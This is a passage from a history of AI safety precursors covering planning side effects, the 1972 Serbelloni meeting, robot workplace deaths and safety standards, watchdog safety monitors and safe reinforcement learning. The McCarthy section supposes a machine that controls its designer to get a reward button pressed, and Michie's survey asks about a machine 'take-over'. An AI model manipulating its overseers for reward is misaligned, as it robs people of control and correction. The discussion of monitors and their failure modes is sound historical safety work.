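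David Chapman put this style of planning on a firmer mathematical footing in 1987. He stated exactly when a condition is guaranteed to hold at a given point in a plan whose order is only partly settled. His planner, TWEAK, was sound and complete, meaning that any plan it returned would work, and that it could find a plan if one existed. David McAllester and David Rosenblitt published an improved formulation in 1991. A year later, Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld described UCPOP, which could also handle actions whose effects depended on circumstances or applied to every object of a certain kind. By then planners had three standard ways to deal with a threat:

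- Demotion places the threatening action before the producer.
- Promotion places it after the consumer.
- Confrontation applies when the damaging effect occurs only in certain circumstances. The planner adds a subgoal to make sure that those circumstances do not arise.

If none of these is possible, the planner abandons that version of the plan and tries another.

The planner can solve the three-block problem by resolving two threats. B has to be clear before the robot can move it onto C, and B is clear at the start, so the planner links the start to that move. Putting A on B would cover B. That action cannot come before the start, so the planner schedules it after the move of B. Similarly, C has to be clear before the robot can take it off A, and putting B on C would cover C, so B must move after C. These two constraints give the three-step plan, and the robot never has to undo anything.

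Confrontation is closer to what a person would call avoiding a side effect, a change that an agent causes while pursuing its goal but that is not part of the goal. In an example for UCPOP, a briefcase is at home with a pay cheque inside it, and the goal is to have the briefcase at the office and the pay cheque at home. Moving the briefcase also moves its contents, which threatens the link that keeps the pay cheque at home. Because the planner cannot put the move before the start of the plan or after its end, it confronts the threat by requiring that the pay cheque not be in the briefcase during the move, and adds a step to take it out. Other objects can stay in the briefcase.

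The planner leaves the pay cheque at home only because the goal mentions it. If the goal were just to have the briefcase at the office, there would be no link for the pay cheque's position, and the pay cheque would travel to the office without producing a threat. The program would ignore this effect despite having a correct description of it. A designer can correct the case of the spoon in the cup, where the effect is missing from the model, by improving the operator, but that would not help with the pay cheque.

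A planner with a perfect model can also satisfy a goal in a way that the person who set it would hate, which is Wiener's problem of literal obedience. Suppose the goal is to have every book in the briefcase, and the planner has an action that destroys books. When UCPOP's designers extended it to handle such actions, the goal became a logical formula requiring that each book either be in the briefcase or no longer be a book. A plan that burned every book outside the briefcase would meet this goal and leave no threat unresolved.

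### Protecting what the goal does not mention

A goal in classical planning describes only the state at the end of the plan. It can specify that breakfast be ready, but not that the robot stay inside the house the whole time it is cooking. By the late 1980s, some planning researchers were studying requirements that also cover what happens during the plan. Weld and Etzioni later discussed several of these requirements in relation to their proposal for agents that avoid causing harm.

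They found a precursor of one part of it, a rule against disturbing protected conditions, in Robert Wilensky's work and, more extensively, in Luria's 1988 Berkeley thesis, *Knowledge Intensive Planning*. Both treated the matter as "goal conflict". Ordinary planners already handled conflicts between parts of a single request, as in the three-block problem. The idea applies to side effects if the planner also represents goals that a person has but does not mention. Someone who asks for more disk space usually also wants to keep their files, and a planner with that goal can detect that deleting them would conflict with it.

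Drummond (1989) worked on behavioural constraints, which apply while an agent acts and not just when it finishes. Weld and Etzioni understood such a constraint as requiring the agent to make a condition true over a particular period. They saw two drawbacks for their purpose. An agent would have to correct violations that already existed when it began. There is also no general procedure for deciding whether a set of such constraints is consistent, so a user might give an agent instructions that it could not follow.

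Hammond, Converse and Grass (1992) studied how agents stabilise their environments. Weld and Etzioni cited their brief discussion of "clean up plans" as a precursor of the other part of the proposal, under which an agent restores what it has disturbed. They also used stabilisation to explain why cleaning up is often easy. People have arranged many environments for it, for example by installing dishwashers or making computer commands reversible. Cleaning up can also benefit the agent itself, since an agent that returns the pans to the cupboard will find them there the next time it cooks.

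These three lines of work came nearer to the side-effects problem than the causal-link planners did, because they dealt with conditions that a single request might not include. But the case for calling them anticipations rests on a 1994 comparison by Weld and Etzioni, who said that their own advances over Luria and Hammond included precise definitions, a way to build the two rules into standard planning algorithms, and an analysis of the computation required. If that is right, the earlier researchers had recognised the kind of conflict involved but had not produced a general technique that other planners could use.

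### Tools for a problem that planners had not posed

The vocabulary of early planning research can make it look more concerned with safety than it was. "Protection", "violation" and "threat" referred to conditions that the plan needed. Tate (1975) titled a section of his doctoral thesis "Beneficial side effects", which suggests that he did not regard unrequested changes as bad in themselves. Weld and Etzioni looked for ideas about harm in research on "plan quality", but found that most of it was about making one action serve several goals, so that plans would be shorter and use fewer resources.

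Planning researchers did form a community, but their aim was to make planners work. Tate analysed the failures of STRIPS and HACKER, Chapman formalised a simple version of the test that NONLIN used, and McAllester and Rosenblitt improved on Chapman's planner. These researchers worked at different institutions and corrected one another's methods over two decades, which had been missing from the exchange between Wiener and Samuel.

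Avoiding harmful side effects requires predicting what else an action will change and deciding which of those changes matter. Planning researchers made progress on prediction, at least where someone had described every action correctly, and found an efficient way to check the predicted changes against a list of conditions. They mostly did not ask where the list should come from, because the goal and the preconditions of the actions supplied it. On this evidence, classical planning researchers developed tools for the side-effects problem but did not anticipate the problem. Luria may be an exception, if the conflicts he studied included interests that users had not stated.

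The planning tools passed directly into safety research in at least one case. Weld was a co-author of UCPOP, and he and Etzioni wrote that they were extending the methods of Tate, Chapman, McAllester and Rosenblitt, and Penberthy and Weld to detect potential harm. They could do this because a causal link works the same way whether the condition it protects matters to the plan or only to a bystander. The method required a list of each action's effects. The learning systems that later researchers tried to restrain with side-effect penalties often lack such a list.

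## 1970 to 1983: AI researchers debate their own responsibility

In June 1972, ten men spent five days discussing what intelligent machines might do to society. They met at the Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. Among them were John McCarthy and Cordell Green, who had both worked on the logic of early planning. The group drew up a list of dangers but did not agree on any further work. Historians paid the meeting almost no attention until Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed it from the archives of the foundation and of Donald Michie, who organised the meeting.

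### How Michie organised the meeting

Michie had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and then a geneticist, and by 1972 he directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh University. He and the foundation corresponded about the meeting for almost two years, beginning in August 1970. In April 1971 he intended to call it "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", and he described its subject only in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. By the time the meeting took place, its title was *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. Powell argues that the new title shifted attention from what researchers ought to do to what their work might lead to, and allowed benefits to be discussed too.

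Michie had written nothing substantial on the subject, so he supported his application with a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped him found the department. Gregory thought the social history of engineering could show how harm arises from causes that nobody notices at the time. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and so to illness. He also argued that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to have a machine judge, because the question was a moral one. Gregory had left Edinburgh by then and did not go to Italy.

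Besides Michie, McCarthy and Green, the academics were Peter Landin of Queen Mary College and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The only member from outside computing was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. Her husband insisted she was a full member, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green's outline of the discussions omits her. Olson wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

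The preparatory reading was just as narrow. Michie included the 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines by I. J. Good, a close friend from Bletchley Park. He also included McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's paper describing the frame problem and Green's paper on answering questions by proving theorems, neither of which mentions social effects. He did include a recent article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who objected to essays that relied on computer scientists to protect the public from computers. Powell lists Norbert Wiener's 1960 article, which warned about literal obedience, among the works Michie could have used but did not.

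### The dangers and the remedies

Green's unpublished outline records six dangers:

- People lose freedom as they hand decisions over to machines.
- People lose control because they cannot understand complex systems.
- Autonomous networks that run cities disregard human values.
- Political "megalomaniacs" use intelligent machines to gain or keep power.
- Democracies become tyrannical as they get better at watching, persuading and coercing people.
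- Countries engage in cut-throat competition over machine intelligence.

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in *Nature*, described how people might lose control of a city. Computer networks already handled some urban services, and Michie expected ordinary computing to connect the systems for electricity, traffic, police, banking, hospitals and much else. He thought these networks would probably later gain the ability to plan and make decisions, as a by-product of research on robots for space and the oceans. People in cities might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This could happen even if no machine was as intelligent as a person or had aims of its own. Michie's scenario went further than Wiener's worry that an operator would understand a machine's actions too late, because people in the city might never understand them.

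To address this, the group proposed auditing procedures for computer programs, research on "program-understanding programs" and "system-understanding systems", and programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. Green's outline suggested that the state should guard against the megalomaniacs by controlling access to large databases and monitoring critical points in society. It also raised the possibility of computers filtering and checking proposals for new policies.

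Only auditing was close to something an engineer could have done. Michie did not say what a program-understanding program would examine, what it would report, or how anyone would know the report was right. People would also have to understand that program or trust it without understanding it. Good's earlier hope that an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it raised the same difficulty.

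The members signed a cautious conclusion that did not commit them to any action or further study. In it, they acknowledged that computing and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences" but held that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

### What computer scientists expected

Michie gave the members the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would approximate adult human intelligence and when the research would produce significant industrial benefits. He also asked whether intelligent machines would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, leave it unaffected or cause it to atrophy, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

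Michie's *Nature* article reports answers from 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Powell identifies this as the same survey, sent to a larger group, though according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. According to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent only after more than 50 years. No such machine existed by 2022, so the largest group was right.

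Most respondents thought success would enhance human culture. About half of those who answered the question about a takeover called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". These answers are a poor guide to how large a risk respondents had in mind, because they give no probabilities and Michie did not report how many people skipped the question. But they do show that in 1972 worry about machines taking control was common among people who worked on the technology, as well as being held by novelists and a few mathematicians.

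Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) presented a Delphi study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts in this study estimated when various hypothetical products would exist as prototypes and go on sale, and judged whether the products' effects on society were likely and desirable.

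The same four researchers described the study for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). The forty-one experts who took part expected prototypes of factory robots that could coordinate hand and eye by about 1980, and typewriters that took dictation by the mid-1980s. Another proposed product would monitor streams of data, connect facts and draw conclusions from them. According to the article, governments might use it to monitor citizens. Answering all three rounds of the study took about five hours, and some experts who disliked the approach replied half-heartedly.

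The article was more specific about physical safety than Green's list. Some mobile robots were already fast and powerful enough to injure a person. Its authors, two of whom worked at the institute that had built Shakey, asked whether designers should be free to send autonomous devices into streets, homes and offices without a review. They also asked who would validate the formula a machine used to make judgements, and who would decide whether it was antisocial. They suggested a review board like those in medicine, with members from AI research and, where necessary, legal and political advisers. The board could recommend laws, set standards and issue safety guidelines for robots that worked around people. They did not say who should set it up or pay for it.

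### Was it too early?

Powell argues that members of the Serbelloni group were being disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research. They had speculated about dates and dangers throughout the meeting, but they put off any action that might restrict their work. Powell attributes this to their confidence in the technology and their fear of losing money.

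Powell's evidence about funding concerns the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who was reviewing AI research for the British government. He submitted his report in 1972, and the Science Research Council published it the following year. Lighthill recommended moving funds from "building robots" to biomedical and industrial applications, and he was especially critical of Michie's research. Michie knew before the meeting that the report threatened his funding. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either support the field or "get with it". Powell suggests that this pressure may help explain why the meeting, which Michie had planned around threats, gave roughly equal space to benefits. Other members probably knew about the review too, since Lighthill (1973) thanks Green, McCarthy and Robinson as well as Michie in the acknowledgements in *Part I Artificial Intelligence*.

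The timing fits, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the group. Seven of the ten members worked for American or Japanese institutions, and Lighthill was advising on British funding. Powell notes that the British and American governments were both cutting support for basic research, which might have worried the Americans. Even so, Michie, who had the most to lose from Lighthill's report, tried hardest to continue the discussions. Funding therefore explains the emphasis on benefits better than it explains why nobody else wanted to continue. Powell says further research is needed to establish how money and belief influenced each member.

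In McCarthy's case the charge of disingenuousness also depends on his exact words. Powell takes the phrase "too early to speculate" from a book by Margaret Boden, and corrects its claim in the same passage that McCarthy refused to attend the conference. But McCarthy had told Michie in April 1972 that he was willing to speculate at length. He thought programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that they might take five years or five hundred because nobody had made the necessary discoveries. He thought policy could wait, since anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it would also know much more about its consequences. Powell quotes him as expecting that with AI "we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". McCarthy doubted that the conference would be useful.

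This argument for delay is sincere, but it assumes that people will understand intelligence before they build intelligent machines. McCarthy recognised that a system might instead improve itself in ways its makers did not understand, and he thought this could be dangerous without precautions. If such a machine's goal were to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. Turing had not suggested that his learning machine might manipulate its schoolmaster. McCarthy thought existing work of this kind was too primitive to be a threat. As Powell points out, researchers later largely abandoned symbolic AI for neural networks, and McCarthy's reason for waiting applies much less well to machines that people train without understanding how they work.

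A more charitable explanation for the group's caution is that the technology really was far off. The poll supports this. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that the respondents did not seem especially optimistic and that almost three quarters of their forecasts had still not proved wrong. Muehlhauser found that histories of AI broadly agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level intelligence would be. Where the harms that Green listed did occur, they came about through methods that the group had not considered, so tools for understanding the programs of 1972 might have been of little use later.

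In 1972, human-level machines seemed too far off to justify writing rules about a machine take-over, but that reason did not apply to every item on the list. Michie expected the urban networks to grow out of conventional computing regardless of progress in AI, and governments did not need human-level machines to search large databases. The group could have started work on auditing and surveillance without settling when a machine would match a human adult.

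### Weizenbaum and his critics

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum condemned AI researchers for failing to question their effect on humanity and called them an "artificial intelligentsia". Michie and McCarthy wrote hostile reviews. Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" and said that he himself believed reason, knowledge and technology were, on balance, forces for good.

Powell shows that the debate was not simply a fight between one dissenter and a complacent profession, though historians have often described it that way. Michie had circulated Weizenbaum's work four years earlier, and both men worried about programs that nobody could understand, unintended effects, and what computers would do to people's view of themselves. Weizenbaum was therefore wrong if he meant that none of his colleagues had raised such questions, but he had a stronger case if he meant that they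 had not let the answers affect their research.

The Serbelloni group and Weizenbaum differed most over what to do. The group wanted programs to explain other programs, which would put computer scientists in charge of protecting people from computers. Weizenbaum had rejected that arrangement in 1972 and wanted "human answers" to human questions. They were arguing over whether AI research deserved trust, and neither side had to make a particular program safer to win the argument.

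### Why the list produced no research programme

Michie kept trying to interest his colleagues for several years. In 1973 he applied for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same working party and some additional experts, although Balfour had warned him that the other members showed little support for the idea. He then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. By then he was looking outside AI for people to invite, including the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and some time before 1984 he proposed an Edinburgh course covering the social aspects of AI. The only preliminary reading he recommended was the 1973 paper by Firschein and colleagues.

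The list probably drew no response because it did not give researchers a problem they could work on. In planning, anyone could try the three-block puzzle, see where a program went wrong and publish a planner that did better. Nobody at Serbelloni produced an equivalent puzzle for loss of control, so a researcher who wanted to build a program-understanding program had no example to start from and no way to compare the result with someone else's. Secrecy does not explain the lack of response. Green's outline stayed in the archives, but Michie had published the danger to cities and the proposed remedies in *Nature*.

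The preference for forecasting made this worse. A poll can show when experts expect a machine and whether they fear it, but repeating the poll only produces newer opinions. The membership also contributed, because the AI researchers had other work that brought them grants and publications, and people who studied power and institutions professionally had not taken part. McCarthy, one of the most influential members, also had a principled reason to wait. The concern was documented, and the people who held it already belonged to a research community, but that community was organised around making machines intelligent.

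Michie eventually returned to one item on the list. In 1983 he and Danny Kopec wrote a report on the dangers of machine reasoning that people cannot follow because the machine represents a problem differently from how people think about it. Expert systems were in commercial use by then, so researchers could study the difficulty in working programs and not only in imagined cities. In *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, Vlaanderen (1994) treated a mismatch of this kind as a problem in knowledge engineering, the work of turning specialists' knowledge into a form a program can use.

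## 1979 to 2012: Robot accidents, safety standards and robots that learn

Firschein and colleagues had suggested in the early 1970s that a board should review autonomous machines that would work around people. By then, factories were installing programmable arms strong enough to crush someone. After several workers died, government agencies and standards committees wrote rules for keeping people out of the robots' way. From the 1990s, machine-learning researchers studied how to stop a robot from doing damage while it was still learning what its actions did.

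### Three deaths

Robert Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where automated vehicles built by Litton Industries fetched parts from storage racks. On 25 January 1979 the system was not working properly, so he climbed into the racks to collect parts by hand. A one-ton vehicle was still running, and its arm struck and killed him. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, the plant had a procedure for tagging machines out of service, but nobody had taught it to him. His family sued, alleging that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered a division of Litton to pay them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

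Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981 while trying to repair a robot arm. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over the fence instead. According to Hackaday, he then accidentally set the arm moving while it was in manual mode. It crushed him in front of colleagues who did not know how to turn it off.

A death in the United States in July 1984 is much better documented, because the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research agency, sent investigators about a month later. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience of die casting. His robot took a casting from one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a trimming press, in a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about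 a minute. Two horizontal rails and a gate guarded the robot. The gate had an interlock, a switch that stops a machine when someone opens its guard, but the rails left a gap of 32 inches (81 cm) at one end and 19 inches (48 cm) at the other.

The operator went in while the robot was running, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. A worker at the next machine heard the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes and went to check. Colleagues could not free the operator with the robot's hand-held control, but the director of manufacturing freed him with one from another robot. The operator died five days later.

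The company had installed the pole to stop the arm if it moved erratically. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert to employers, suggested that the man had thought he was safe because he was standing outside the arm's work area.

Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the major factor may have been the worker's behaviour, because his instructors and workmates had warned him not to go in. Their findings point at least as strongly to the design. The rails had gaps, the pole created the trap, and the robot could not back away when it met resistance.

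### Why the 1984 death counted as the first

Sanderson and colleagues called the 1984 death the first publicly documented robot-related fatality in the United States. But Williams had died five years earlier, and Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists him as the first in the world. Sanderson and colleagues do not mention him, so any explanation of the discrepancy is partly guesswork.

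One likely reason is that they used the Robot Institute of America's definition of a robot. It defines a robot as a reprogrammable, multifunctional manipulator that moves materials, parts or tools through variable programmed motions. A die-casting arm easily fits this definition. The machine that killed Williams stored and retrieved parts, so an engineer could reasonably class it as warehouse equipment. But it also moved parts automatically, so the definition does not clearly exclude it.

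The investigators may also have been unaware of the earlier death. NIOSH learned of the 1984 case from a county coroner, through a voluntary scheme for reporting product-related deaths. *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, more cautiously called the 1984 death the "first identified" robot-related fatality in the country. Sanderson and colleagues urged manufacturers, users and agencies to adopt a universal definition of a robot so that they could count injuries reliably.

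The institute's definition does not require a machine to sense, plan or learn. Most of these robots repeated a sequence someone had taught them, so protecting people from them was AI safety only if AI includes any reprogrammable machine.

### Fences and interlocks

The 1984 accident resembled four fatal ones in Japan. Sanderson and colleagues noted that all five victims were experienced and had entered the robot's working area to fix a problem. All had bypassed a safety measure, knowingly or not, and the robot struck each of them from behind and pushed him against other equipment. One of the Japanese victims, a repairman who climbed over a fence, may have been Urada.

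Robots also seemed dangerous compared with other machines. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) cites a Swedish study that found 15 accidents among 270 robots over two and a half years, or one for every 45 robot-years. Industrial presses, previously the most hazardous machines, had one for every 50 machine-years. The difference is small, and the robot rate is based on only 15 accidents.

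NIOSH issued its alert in December 1984. An American national standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, followed in 1986, and OSHA published its guidelines in September 1987. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) established its standard, ISO 10218, in 1992.

All of them relied heavily on separating people from robots. A fence protects people whatever the robot is programmed to do, provided it stands beyond the robot's furthest reach and nobody can get past it. Because people can step around or climb over low rails and chains, OSHA accepted them only where a hazard analysis found little danger and a proper fence was not feasible.

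An interlock on the fence's gate stops the robot when the gate opens. To restart the robot, someone must close the gate and operate a switch outside the fence, so that a worker who walks in and lets the gate swing shut does not set the arm moving. Since an interlock cannot detect a person who climbs the fence, NIOSH recommended a backup, such as a pressure-sensitive floor or a curtain of light beams. OSHA wanted such devices to be fail-safe, so that a broken sensor would not leave the robot running unprotected.

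Some engineers planned for mistakes more explicitly than NIOSH, which had blamed the die-cast operator. Sugimoto and Ikeda (1988), at a research institute of the Japanese Ministry of Labour, assumed in *The Construction of Man-Machine Interface for Remote Control Robot* that operators would inevitably give robots wrong commands. They proposed a main interlock on the robot's side to monitor safety, with a supplementary one to support it.

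### Speed limits and emergency stops

A fence does not protect people who work inside it. Programmers usually taught a robot by moving it through a task with a hand-held control, and they often stood within its reach. According to OSHA, studies in Sweden and Japan found that many accidents happened during programming, adjustment, cleaning and repair. The American standard therefore required a slow speed of no more than 25 centimetres per second. Designers had to ensure that no single foreseeable malfunction could make any axis exceed that limit.

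The purpose was to give people time to react:

distance moved = robot speed × reaction time

Helander and Karwan describe a Japanese experiment in which 11 people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and it moved towards them instead. On average they took 0.53 seconds to release the button. The researchers used 1.42 seconds to allow for slower reactions. In that time, an arm travels about 20 centimetres at 14 centimetres per second, the speed Japan's safety association recommended as the automatic setting for teaching, and about 36 centimetres at the American limit. Helander and Karwan called the American limit "clearly arbitrary" and reported that members of the committees concerned recognised this.

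People may also misjudge when it is safe to approach a robot. In another Japanese experiment, a robot dropped a part and paused, and students estimated how dangerous it would be to pick the part up. They judged pauses of three or four seconds completely safe at any arm speed, but Nagamachi, who ran the experiment, thought even these would be unsafe in a factory. Helander and Karwan doubted that students in a laboratory would behave like robot operators, but they agreed that even experienced operators struggled to tell whether a stopped robot had finished, had broken down or was waiting for the next step in its program.

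An emergency stop overrides every other control, and OSHA wanted one within reach wherever people might need it. But cutting the power can make a heavy arm drop or fling the object it is holding, so OSHA recommended brakes that counteract the arm's momentum.

*The Real-Time Control System of the Horizontal Workstation Robot* is a manual for a large hydraulic robot at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the US government's measurement laboratory. In it, Wavering and Fiala (1987) warned that an emergency stop removed the hydraulic pressure and let the arm sink under its own weight. If the arm was about to hit something, the operator had to restore the pressure at once, which made the end of the arm jump about ten inches (25 cm). They advised people to reduce the speed to zero instead of using the emergency stop if there was time. Turing's proposal to turn off the power at strategic moments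 assumes that a machine is harmless once it is off, which was not true of this robot.

ISO 10218 remains the main international standard and now has two parts, one for robot manufacturers and one for complete installations. ISO revised both in 2025, adding guidance on people and robots working side by side that it had previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. The 2012 edition of the American standard was a national adoption of the two ISO parts, according to ISHN's *ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012*. Robots continued to kill people, and Hackaday puts the number of deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015 at 61 or more.

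### Sensors and a second computer

Engineers at NBS thought permanent barriers were inadequate, because they did not protect the person teaching a robot and made a factory hard to rearrange. They wanted the robot's control system to detect people and respond to them. Kilmer (1982), in *Safety Sensor System for Industrial Robots*, presented this work at a conference in Detroit. What appears to be the same system features in a longer report that Kilmer helped write for the US Air Force, Albus, Barbera and colleagues (1981), in *Robotics Support Project for the Air Force ICAM Program*. It divides the sensors into three levels:

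- Level I detects a person crossing the edge of the workstation.
- Level II detects a person between that edge and the space the robot can reach.
- Level III detects a person very close to the arm, such as a programmer, and has to react fastest.

The prototype guarded a research robot called the Stanford Arm. Eleven pressure mats covered the floor around its reach, and stepping on one turned on a warning light. Another mat covered the floor within its reach, and stepping on that stopped the arm. Five ultrasonic sensors, similar to those in a self-focusing camera, provided a further check. Each sent out a pulse of sound and timed the echo:

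distance = speed of sound × echo time ÷ 2

The computer stopped the arm if an object was closer than a preset distance. The engineers had considered burglar alarms that detect movement, but the robot's own motion would have set them off.

The arm resumed its task as soon as the person left. This avoided long interruptions, but a sensor that wrongly registered an empty space could restart the robot beside someone. OSHA's rule for gates prevented this by requiring a deliberate restart from outside. The prototype also had no Level III sensors. When researchers had to work within the arm's reach, where they were in most danger, they put the other sensors on standby and relied on a large emergency button.

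Albus and colleagues also wrote a program that drew the robot in the positions it was about to take, so an engineer could notice serious programming errors before the arm moved. Each picture took about 15 minutes to produce, so the engineer could check only a few positions.

The bureau then added a second computer, called a "watchdog", to a robot in a machining workstation. *Watchdog Safety Computer Design and Implementation* (Kilmer, McCain and colleagues, 1984) describes the computer, which was meant to prevent damage to equipment, not injuries to people. It checked the robot's operations during programming, automatic running, debugging and repair so that it could intervene before an unwanted condition occurred. *Hierarchical Controlled, Sensory Interactive Robot in the Automated Manufacturing Research Facility* (McCain, 1985) lists the watchdog among the systems the bureau had developed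 for the robot, along with its main control system, 3-D vision and a gripper with sensors.

The watchdog is an early example of a safety monitor, a separate device or program that checks another system's actions and can block or stop them. The monitor is separate mainly because the fault may be in the main computer. If a programming error sends the arm towards the machine tool, the same error may affect a check within that program, and if the computer freezes, the check stops too. A monitor can also be simpler than the system it checks, because it only has to detect forbidden conditions. But it will not help if both computers depend on the same faulty sensor, or if its designers failed to foresee a condition. Engineers also used safety monitors with expert systems.

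Fikes and Nilsson's program for monitoring Shakey would not have responded to damage that did not affect the plan. The watchdog checked for damage whether or not the damage interfered with the robot's task, so it was closer to a general safeguard against side effects. Its designers still had to decide in advance which conditions were unacceptable.

### An excavator that chose its own movements

The Lancaster University Computerised Intelligent Excavator, or LUCIE, had a better claim to be called AI than most factory robots because it could dig a trench to a set depth in various kinds of ground without a driver. In *Safety Critical Systems for Robot Excavation*, Zhang, Bradley and Seward (1993) wrote that its ability to define and carry out its own operations gave it "an enormous potential for initiating hazardous actions".

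They used a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through an operation step by step, ask how each step could depart from what they intended, and trace the causes and consequences. For LUCIE, the steps included lowering the bucket, penetrating the ground, lifting the soil, turning to dump it and driving to the next position. The main hazard was a collision with people, vehicles or structures. Because the bucket had to hit the ground to dig, the system could not simply avoid all contact and had to distinguish uneven earth from an obstacle.

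The study divided the site into six zones according to what the excavator could still do about an object in each.

| Zone | Location | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately around the digging arm | Contact would probably cause severe damage |
| 2 | Within the arm's full reach | The risk is as high as in Zone 1, so people must stay out |
| 3 | Beyond reach but within stopping distance | If the excavator is driving, an emergency stop comes too late |
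| 4 | Beyond stopping distance but too close to steer around | An emergency stop can prevent a collision |
| 5 | Far enough away to steer around | The excavator can change its path |
| 6 | Outer limit of the working area | A fence, light beams, mats or cameras can detect people entering |

A stationary excavator poses little direct danger to someone in Zone 3, unless it throws its load. Once it starts driving, even a perfect emergency stop will not prevent it from hitting that person. The zones therefore take both distance and speed into account, as the limits for factory robots had done, but they move with the machine. Zhang and colleagues proposed a laser rangefinder for Zone 5 and ultrasonic sensors for Zones 2 to 4, possibly with infrared sensors to detect people.

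They described this as an initial design, and a parallel study covered safety-critical software. They had not yet shown that the sensors would detect people reliably on a building site. But someone who knew the excavator's reach, speed and stopping distance could work out where a person would be in danger, so the zones did not depend on fully predicting its decisions.

NBS, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later developed a similar idea for robots that share a workspace with people. A NIST prototype that supported work on ISO/TS 15066 used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people or other moving objects and calculated a safe separation distance from them. Unlike a fenced area, the protected area could change as they moved.

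### Learning without a fatal mistake

LUCIE's designers knew the steps it would use to dig a trench, whereas a reinforcement learning program gradually learns which actions work best by trying them and receiving a numerical reward or penalty for the results. Samuel's checkers program could lose any number of games without hurting anyone, but a robot that learns by trial and error may break something on its first bad attempt. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without taking actions that cause unacceptable or irreversible harm, and researchers later listed it among the problems of AI safety.

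Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as a robot's possible positions and battery levels
- the actions available in each state
- the probability that an action in one state will lead to each possible next state
- a reward or cost for each step

In a Markov decision process, an action can have several possible results, each with a probability, whereas a STRIPS operator gave each action one certain result. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The learner usually does not know the probabilities at first and has to learn them by acting. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

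Most methods look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. If c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of successive steps, the total is:

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

In a 1994 paper on risk in reinforcement learning, Matthias Heger pointed out that a policy can have a low average cost and still occasionally lead to disaster. He proposed choosing the policy whose worst possible total cost is lowest. Later costs count for less in this total, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

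Suppose a robot can take a short route that usually costs 1 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision costing 500. The expected cost is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 500, or about 1.5. A longer route always costs 2. A robot that minimises expected cost takes the short route, while one that uses Heger's criterion takes the long one. The criterion's main weakness is that the second robot would still take the long route if the chance of a collision were one in a billion. Almost every useful action has some remote chance of a bad outcome, a difficulty that Asimov's First Law also faced.

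Heger's learning method keeps an estimate Q of the worst-case cost of taking action a in state s. After each step, it applies this rule:

new Q(s, a) = the larger of old Q(s, a) and c + γ × (lowest Q available in the next state)

The estimates start low and can only rise. The method does not need to know the probabilities, but a bad outcome has to occur before it learns that an action can lead to disaster. The final policy can therefore be cautious even though the learning process is not safe.

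Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto published a paper in 2002 on what they called safe reinforcement learning. Their learner chose among controllers that engineers had designed in advance, rather than choosing individual motor commands. The engineers made sure that any sequence of choices would be safe, because switching between controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

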